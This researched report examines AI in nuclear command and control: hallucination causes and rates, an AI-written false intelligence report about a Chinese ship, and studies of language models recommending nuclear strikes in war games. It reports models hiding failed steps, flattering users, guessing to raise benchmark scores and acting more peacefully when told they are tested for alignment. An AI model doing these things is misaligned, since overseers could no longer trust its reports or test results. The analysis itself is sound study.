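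A president could end launch on warning through a policy change alone, without any other country's agreement. The military would also have to change its exercises and checklists, or officers might still press for a quick launch when an alarm came. Other countries would find it hard to verify a promise to wait, which is one reason some reformers want to physically take the missiles off alert, despite Greg Weaver's fear of a race to put them back. Russia might not follow in either case, because it keeps more of its warheads on land-based missiles than on submarines and has more to lose by waiting. If only the United States decided to wait, it would protect Russia from American false alarms but remain exposed to Russian ones.

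## How AI tools produce false information and how it could reach a leader

A president who waited for the first explosion would soon find out whether a report of incoming missiles was false. A false report about an enemy's plans or a ship's cargo can go uncorrected for much longer. People have always written such reports, and software now helps write them. In the spring of 2026, American aircraft took off for an operation against a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

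Many chatbot mistakes are hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact without support in its sources. The process is more like a student guessing in an exam than the disorder of perception the word suggests.

### Why language models produce falsehoods

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it until it closely imitates the text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust it further to make it more useful and accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced hallucinations to both stages. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

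Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person with a date. Einstein's appears in many documents, so models rarely get it wrong. An obscure person's may appear in one obituary or nowhere. Pretraining still teaches the model to follow "was born on" with a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The researchers asked a model called DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

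Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every document is correct. They compared writing a true statement with an easier task, recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers showed that

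share of false output ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − a correction.

The correction has two parts. The first is the number of valid answers divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays. The second is how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining also tends to make small. So if a model misclassified 10 per cent of the statements about birthdays, at least about 20 per cent of the birthdays it produced would be false.

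A rule of thumb for facts without a pattern also draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model would be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

This matters for intelligence work, which is largely about obscure facts, such as who commands a unit or what a ship took on board. An analyst can give the model documents to work from instead of relying on its training. That should help, but a model can also contradict text it has been given. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. A related model that writes out its reasoning step by step counted correctly, so some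 of these errors disappear as models improve.

Post-training removes many falsehoods, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses.

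The researchers propose that each test question should state the price of a mistake. If the instructions set a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake costs 9 points, and an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 2 points on average. On an ordinary test, the same answer gains 0.7.

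An intelligence service could in principle set a very high confidence threshold for any claim that might justify an attack, but it would then have to accept many more unanswered questions. The method also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and post-training can make it a worse guide. The researchers reprint graphs of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whose confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training and matched it less closely afterwards.

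The proof about pretraining is stronger than the argument about tests, because Kalai and colleagues identify an incentive in the tests but do not measure how many hallucinations it causes. They also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know", but it would be of little use to an analyst with a new question.

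### How often models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for leading models in 2026 range from 4 to 94 per cent, and they are easy to misread. Many come from AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those for which the model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know.

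*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog arrowtsx.dev, lists the rates in June: 28 per cent for GLM-5.2, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8, 48 for Claude Fable 5, 86 for GPT-5.5 and 94 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2 per cent for the Google model on a revised version of the test, the lowest rate for any model that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Voss describes this as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates, but under the definition above it would be a share only of the questions the model failed to get right.

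Suppose that a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. At a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, it would answer about 34 of the other 40 incorrectly, so more than a third of its answers would be false. At 4.2 per cent, it would answer only one or two incorrectly, and fewer than 3 per cent of its answers would be false. Users would notice the difference at once, but a wrong answer from the model with the lower rate might do more damage because they would have less reason to check it.

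Rankings by accuracy alone can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual knowledge, measured by accuracy. Guessing does not lower a model's score in such a ranking, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues described.

Models also give inconsistent answers to easy questions. Google DeepMind's test, Humanity's First Exam, measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time it is asked. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4 per cent, which means it got about one question in thirteen wrong at least once. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact described the same problem in the title of its first report on chatbots, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. An officer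 who tested a tool once and got the right answer would have learned little about whether its next answer would be right.

None of these tests resembles a military briefing. A test of factual knowledge measures what a model absorbed in training, but an analyst usually wants a summary of documents the model has just received, and the error rate on one task is a poor guide to the error rate on the other. Longer briefings are also more likely to contain an error. If a briefing contained 40 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent.

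Court records give some idea of what happens when professionals use these tools under pressure. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 cases that did not exist. The tracker doesn't show how often such errors occur, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without a mistake. Opposing lawyers are paid to check citations, but readers of a secret intelligence report may not be able to see its sources, so errors there could be harder to catch.

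An AI tool's answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, the tool might fail to open a file it was supposed to check and not mention this in its answer. A test that only counts false statements would not detect the omission.

### Errors that are not hallucinations

People often call any mistake by an AI system a hallucination, but several other errors have different causes.

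| Error | What goes wrong | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A language model produces a false statement that its sources don't support | A summary of the night's intelligence has enemy submarines leaving port, though no report mentions it |
| Unreported obstacle | A tool fails to complete a step and its output leaves this out | A tool that is supposed to compare a satellite warning with radar data cannot open the radar file, and lists no contradictions |
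| False alarm by a classifier | Software that sorts signals into categories puts a harmless one in the wrong category | The Soviet warning system registers sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust, as in 1983 |
| Unfamiliar situation | The input differs from anything in the training data | A system trained on test launches receives data on a new type of missile |
| Stale input | The data were correct once but are now out of date | An assessment relies on last week's positions of mobile missile launchers |
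| Flattery | A language model's answer leans towards the user's opinion | An adviser who expects an attack asks for signs of one, and the answer omits the evidence against it |
| Deepfake | An adversary fabricates a recording | A video appears to show an enemy president announcing a nuclear strike |

A classifier's false alarms are the easiest errors to manage, because engineers can count them and adjust the system's sensitivity. A less sensitive system gives fewer false alarms but misses more real attacks. A hallucination rate is harder to use to manage errors because it changes with the question, and an analyst rarely knows which questions are hard for the model.

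AI errors in unfamiliar situations are a particular problem in nuclear matters. Kalai and colleagues give a harmless example: some models may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier if the question was rare in their training data. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers can train and test a warning system only on test launches, research rockets and simulations. A low error rate on those would not show how the system would perform in a real attack.

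Real cases can fit more than one row of the table. The 1983 false alarm was a classification error, but it may also have happened because the designers had not prepared the system for that combination of sunlight, cloud and satellite position.

An AI model can work perfectly and still mislead its user if it summarizes an outdated report or is given a deepfake. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that adversaries could fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation aimed at the signs that intelligence officers watch for. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could do the same.

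Flattery can be hard to notice because the answer pleases the person who asked. Advisers could detect some of it by prompting the tool to generate the opposite case. If the case that no attack was coming was just as fluent, they would know that the tool's fluency was not evidence for either view.

### Where armed forces already use AI

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear communications or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. A few months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) had reported that AI was already part of these systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

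The contradiction probably comes from differing definitions of "AI". The Federation's report, which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, includes "classic" AI, or programs that follow rules written by people. The United States uses such programs to combine warning data from several command centres. It has also used narrow AI tools for years to process intercepted signals. Older warning systems had software that did similar work, but few people would have called it AI. Workshop participants were unsure whether the United States was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text, for nuclear command.

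Public evidence of AI use is stronger just outside nuclear command than within it. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military tasks, and Shanahan mentions its image-recognition models as one source of information that could indirectly affect nuclear decisions. American government agencies were testing language models by 2025. The case of the Chinese ship showed that a military analyst had used a chatbot for intelligence during a war.

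Official plans go further. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", though always under human authority. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the strategy covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Neither statement establishes that a language model helps prepare nuclear briefings or options. That remains speculation, and secrecy would make it hard to confirm or rule out.

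The workshop's participants ranked possible uses of AI by risk. They saw little danger in maintenance and logistics, where AI might make weapons safer. They were more worried about using AI, especially generative AI, in communications and in combining intelligence from many sources. They rated war planning, targeting and decision support as the riskiest uses. In general, they trusted AI more where engineers had real data to test it on and people had time to check the results.

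The participants also put early warning among the low-stakes uses, as long as the software only combines streams of data by fixed rules. This is surprising given the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors worked but the equipment that handled their data did not. The participants may have reasoned that officers can compare the combined picture with the separate sensors, as officers did to recognise the error both times. But the stakes are still very high, even if the software is simple and easy to check.

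The ranking is based on opinion rather than measurement, and the workshop was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But the participants knew of no official American guidance or measure they could use instead. They also pointed out that much of the nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI, which gives the government some time to write rules before installing it.

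Supporters of AI in nuclear command hope above all that faster analysis will give the president more time. Some participants feared that it could instead encourage everyone to decide sooner. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways of gaining time. One would be to stop planning for launch on warning, which would gain far more time than any software could save in a seven-minute deliberation.

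### How an error could reach the president

False information could reach a leader most directly through early warning, where software could misclassify harmless data as an attack. Officers would have only minutes to find the mistake, but they have long experience of false alarms, so they would be looking for one, and they could check the warning against separate sensors.

Intelligence analysis is a slower route, but it can also affect early warning. Suppose an AI tool misreads an intercepted message, and a report circulates that an enemy is preparing to strike. If a satellite alarm follows a few days later, officers will judge it in light of that report. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance that a lone satellite warning was real rose from about 1 per cent in peacetime to about 91 per cent in a crisis. The false report would raise the officers' estimate in the same way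 and make a false alarm convincing, even if they reasoned correctly and the sensors worked as usual.

Advisers mostly read summaries, and each round of summarizing loses detail. An analyst might write that a message possibly refers to missile fuel. An AI tool could shorten this to "the enemy is fuelling missiles", and an aide could put that sentence in a briefing. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a nuclear briefing, but it could happen with ordinary office software. Shanahan especially worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. International promises to keep humans in charge of launching weapons don't address this problem, because a human would still make the decision.

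Errors in option planning could go unnoticed for years. Planners need estimates of how many people each strike would kill, what it would destroy and how the enemy would respond. A false estimate from an AI tool could end up in the president's briefcase if nobody caught it. The two strikes in the Iran surveys differed only in their death tolls, so a real choice like that would depend entirely on such estimates. Using AI tools for option planning is also speculative, and how language models themselves choose in simulated crises is a separate problem.

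Conventional systems can affect nuclear decisions without anyone intending it. Shanahan considers a country that uses AI to find its enemy's submarines reliably. The enemy could no longer count on those submarines to retaliate and would have more reason to fire early. A system that didn't work could have the same effect if the enemy believed it worked. The case for waiting out a possible false alarm depends on a country's submarines being safe, so a false report that an adversary had located them would be dangerous even if it didn't mention a missile launch.

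Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He wrote in 2025 that language models were still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for such work. Models have improved since then, but disclosure would still be useful and take little effort. However, a disclosure label doesn't identify which sentence is false, and if nearly every report carried one, readers would soon ignore it. A link from each important claim to the original intercept or photograph would be more helpful, at least to readers with the clearance and time to open it.

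### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report with the help of AI. The analyst gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. With AI's help a second time, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports and circulated it.

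All four of CNN's sources said the military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI, found the error and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

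The danger was that troops would board a ship belonging to another nuclear power, somebody would shoot, and the two governments would be drawn into a conflict. No one was considering a nuclear launch. Many more decisions would have come between the boarding and any use of nuclear weapons, and most would have allowed time to discover the mistake.

The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement, and there is some reason to doubt it. Faucon and Seligman (2025) report in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* that American special operations forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods on their way from China to Iran. The forces destroyed the cargo, which had civilian and military uses, and no war with China followed. Boarding a Chinese ship during a war with Iran could have gone much worse, but it would not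 necessarily have led to fighting.

The earlier raid may also help explain why officers believed the report. If they knew that American forces had seized a cargo on its way from China to Iran a few months before, another suspicious shipment would have seemed plausible, and Jervis would have expected that knowledge to influence how they read the new report.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether its cargo posed any threat, according to *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions. CNN's account relies on four anonymous people, and the many other news stories about the case repeat that account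 without adding independent evidence.

These accounts also do not establish what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have hallucinated the nuclear components, misread an ambiguous word in the manifest, or repeated a false claim from a public source. The wording of the analyst's question could also have steered it towards an alarming answer. Each of these would need a different remedy. A better model might not invent the components, but it could still repeat a false claim from a document it had good reason to treat as reliable.

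The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Most officers would know to be careful with a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the format of an official report made the same claim look like the work of an intelligence service. The problem was also partly organisational. Schuler cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. No common rule required a second person to compare the report with the manifest before it went out.

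### The school in Minab

News reports have linked the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab to outdated information in records that people kept, rather than to something a chatbot made up. If those reports are right, the strike could have happened without any AI.

If an analyst had asked a language model to summarise the old record, even a perfectly accurate summary would have contained the same error. To catch it, someone would have had to check the record's date and look at recent pictures of the building.

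Nuclear planners face the same problem on a longer timescale because they choose targets and write plans years in advance. A place that was a military headquarters when they listed it may be something else by the time a president considers a launch. The president could not notice this in seven minutes.

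## How AI models choose in simulated nuclear crises

An AI tool can give terrible advice even when all its facts are right. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine language models to advise Alpha, a fictional country that was winning a contest with its neighbour Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, it would win without using them, and Beta could not retaliate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 12 of 30 trials in English. In one of them, its stated reason was that launching "eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk".

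That was true under the rules of the game. An analyst can catch a hallucination by comparing it with the source documents, but no document would contradict this recommendation. The recommendation is wrong because it gives no weight to the destruction of a country.

### What makes a recommendation wrong

Whether a choice in a game is an error depends on the standard. Touchent designed the game so that launching scored best, but launching was monstrous by almost any moral standard. Researchers could judge choices against expert opinion instead, but Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) decided against this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a test of AI advice on nuclear policy, because experts can disagree sharply.

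Consistency is a more modest standard. If a model recommends a strike on one occasion and restraint on another when nothing relevant has changed, at least one recommendation is hard to defend. The language of the analysis should not affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike, but it did in Touchent's experiments. When Touchent put the same question to Sonnet in Japanese, it never recommended the strike. In a further experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of trials when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

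But a model can be consistent and still make bad decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of trials in each of the four languages Touchent tried, no matter how unnecessary the strike was.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, a preprint from February 2026. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

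On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 moves that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven involved diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and the remaining ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the moves but no numbers.

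The side that chose the more extreme move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also built in accidents. When a player made a nuclear move, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. The opponent did not find out that the change was unintended.

### Threats, limited use and all-out war

Much of the press coverage conflated threatening to use nuclear weapons, using a few on the battlefield, and destroying the enemy's cities. The table separates them as far as Payne's figures allow. The last three columns cover each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

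| Level reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | three cases | 0% | 7% | 14% |

King's College London told the press that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". That figure is probably a little too high, because the ladder places a threat against cities above a limited strike, so a player that made the threat without firing anything still counts as having passed the level of limited use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave lower figures, about 75 per cent for battlefield use and about half for strategic threats. These are close to the averages for individual players,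 so they may be rates per player rather than per game.

Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. Payne lists 28 moves at the level of limited use or above, not counting each player's last move in a game. Even if all 42 last moves in the 21 games had reached that level, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 moves, or about one in nine.

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the briefing warned of an imminent enemy attack. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and several battlefield strikes, respectively, and the accident rule turned both choices into attacks on cities. Payne set the probability of accidents himself, so these two cases don't show how often a real crisis would escalate by accident. They do illustrate how a single accident can cause all-out war when a player chooses an action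 just short of it.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any of them made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. Payne calls this a refusal to accommodate, which seems slightly harsh, since a side that has gained ground sacrifices those gains by withdrawing. Still, a losing side never gave up anything it had held before the crisis, and an adviser that never suggests doing so would be a poor one in a war that could destroy both countries.

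Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down either. The opponent de-escalated after about a quarter of nuclear moves.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models when there was a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against them but won six of eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline.

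In one of these games, two sides competed for mineral deposits, all of which would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. As in Touchent's game, the model's assessment of the situation was correct. It also treated losing the deposits as worse than risking a nuclear war.

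Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training, in which people rate a model's answers, gave it a high threshold for violence rather than a prohibition, but he grants that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories from those without. In two of the four stories, the players learned that their country or government would not survive defeat, so the stakes may have mattered as much as the time limit.

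A deadline in a game can remove the option of waiting, as the vulnerability of land-based missiles does in a real attack warning. A model that was cautious in every open-ended test might therefore give very different advice under a deadline, when caution matters most. The game's deadline is only a number of turns, though, so it doesn't rush a language model as seven minutes would rush a president.

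### The studies of 2024

Payne's study followed earlier work with weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of fictional countries during a simulated 14-day crisis, with 27 actions to choose from. All five escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some built up their arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

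GPT-4-Base performed worst of the five models, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). It was the only one not trained on human feedback, which is some evidence that such training makes models less violent. This difference is also a reason not to treat GPT-4-Base as typical of the tools an officer would use. The others were Meta's Llama-2-Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. All five are now obsolete.

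In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had national security experts and language models play the same wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The people and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the differences depended on the model and on how the researchers used it. Simulating a discussion among the players, rather than asking directly for a team's decision, changed how aggressive the models were and how many actions they chose. The models also failed to reproduce the influence of the players' backgrounds and preferences.

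Models can be more aggressive than experts, and this study is often cited as proof that they are. However, half of the models' choices matched the experts' choices, and the game had no nuclear options. The models in the study are obsolete, and developers have also replaced the three models Payne tested.

### Different tests of the same model

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI published a much larger test in August 2026. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In these 76, eight models had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

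Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in its answers on escalation, and each of the other models did so in less than 2 per cent of theirs. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest threats so readily could make such threats seem normal.

GPT-5.2 took part in this test as well as in Payne's and Touchent's, which allows a comparison.

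| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game; launching always wins and nobody can retaliate | at least 93% of trials |
| Payne, with deadlines | Leader in a crisis of many turns; the side with more territory wins | 8 of 8 appearances (may include threats against cities) |
| Payne, open-ended | The same, with up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
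| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser answering a single question; no score | under 2% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, and a game with many turns gives a model more chances to use a weapon. Even so, the range is so wide that it makes little sense to ask how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons without describing the situation. Higher stakes alone don't seem to explain the range. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by only 4.2 percentage points.

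The instruction to win may matter more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. They avoided war again after Red received new battlefield nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and caution that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

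Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An adviser who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

The models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers, on average) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). This isn't necessarily a bias, because a good adviser would account for differences in the countries' doctrines.

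Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for the results of an informal test of a newer model. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians living near it. Sonnet chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when the people near the battery were Iranian and in none when they were American. The scenario involved no nuclear weapon, despite the title, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. But an officer who used Sonnet to compare targets would not be warned that the victims' nationality could decide its answer.

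### Objections to the games

A model may treat a simulated crisis as a game. Touchent chose a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. The high launch rates therefore don't show that the same models would recommend a strike to an officer who asked for real advice.

Knowing about a test can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average went down. Without the sentence, the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with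 it, civilian deaths were the most important for 12. The question did not mention nuclear weapons, but the results suggest that a model could seem more peaceful in a laboratory's safety test than when an officer uses it. Awareness of an alignment test seems to suppress violence, while another kind of awareness seems to encourage it, and nobody knows what their combined effect would be in a real briefing.

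Payne's prompts were dramatic. In the scenario that Gemini ended with an all-out attack, the models read in their briefing that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A real crisis would also produce alarming briefings. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so it's not surprising that models wrote about the value of seeming unpredictable. Payne replies that all three models played both leaders, and that each kept its own style in either role.

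Claude gave one of the more sensible answers in the study to the most alarming briefing. It wrote that the intelligence on the enemy's plans had significant gaps, and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It first returned its forces to their starting positions, although it later escalated and won. A model can evidently question a doubtful report of an imminent attack, as Petrov did, but Gemini launched after receiving the same briefing in another game.

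The scoring is a more serious problem. More extreme moves gained territory, and the rules recorded mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A player could therefore destroy the enemy's cities and win, which is unrealistic because the enemy's submarines could still retaliate. The scoring doesn't fully explain the models' choices, since GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost under the same rules. But it makes Payne's figures a poor estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a government whose main goal was survival.

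Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide evidence about models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suspect that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials express their doubts in private. This might explain why models are so quick to suggest threats. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 was trained on the same texts and almost never recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues tested it.

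There is no public evidence that any state has given a chatbot authority to launch, or plans to. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne, who told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that his AI players were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", agrees that nobody is proposing to give AI that control. He is concerned about models that analyse intelligence and assess escalation for human leaders. This is reasonable, but his experiment didn't test it, because no human leader received a model's advice. Studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues did cast models as advisers, but nobody had to decide whether to follow their advice.

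Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that such games can expose faults in a model that might influence decisions, but can't prove that the model is safe. GPT-5.2's record supports this, since its open-ended games alone would have made it look almost too peaceful.

### Comparisons with human players

Payne's study had no human players, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario. Schneider and colleagues ran wargames with human players, but they used different rules and a different crisis, so comparing their results with Payne's would be misleading.

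Lamparth and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also compares a human participant's choices with those of several models, in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. Players chose from a list of actions whose severity an instructor had set. The American player's opening choices included sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, a halt to semiconductor exports and naval operations in the Taiwan Strait. Such comparisons can show which kinds of action a model treats more harshly or mildly than the people who played, but they can't show who was right. The results would also depend on who those people were and what they knew.

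Jensen and colleagues next want to collect experts' answers to their scenarios, which would at least show whether experts disagree with one another as often as the models contradict themselves. But a model that learned to answer as people do would not necessarily be a safer adviser, since half of the Americans in one version of the Iran survey preferred to bomb a city.

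## How well people catch machine errors and what human control requires

A false report or reckless recommendation does no harm if the person who receives it rejects it. Governments depend on this when they promise to keep a human in the loop, which means that a machine cannot complete an action unless a person approves it. Psychologists were testing how well people catch machine errors long before chatbots existed, and people often did badly.

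### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, with too little checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a problem the machine did not flag, which is an error of omission. An officer who passes on a hallucinated report of submarines leaving port has made an error of commission. One who stops watching the radar because the warning software has given no alert is likely to make an error of omission.

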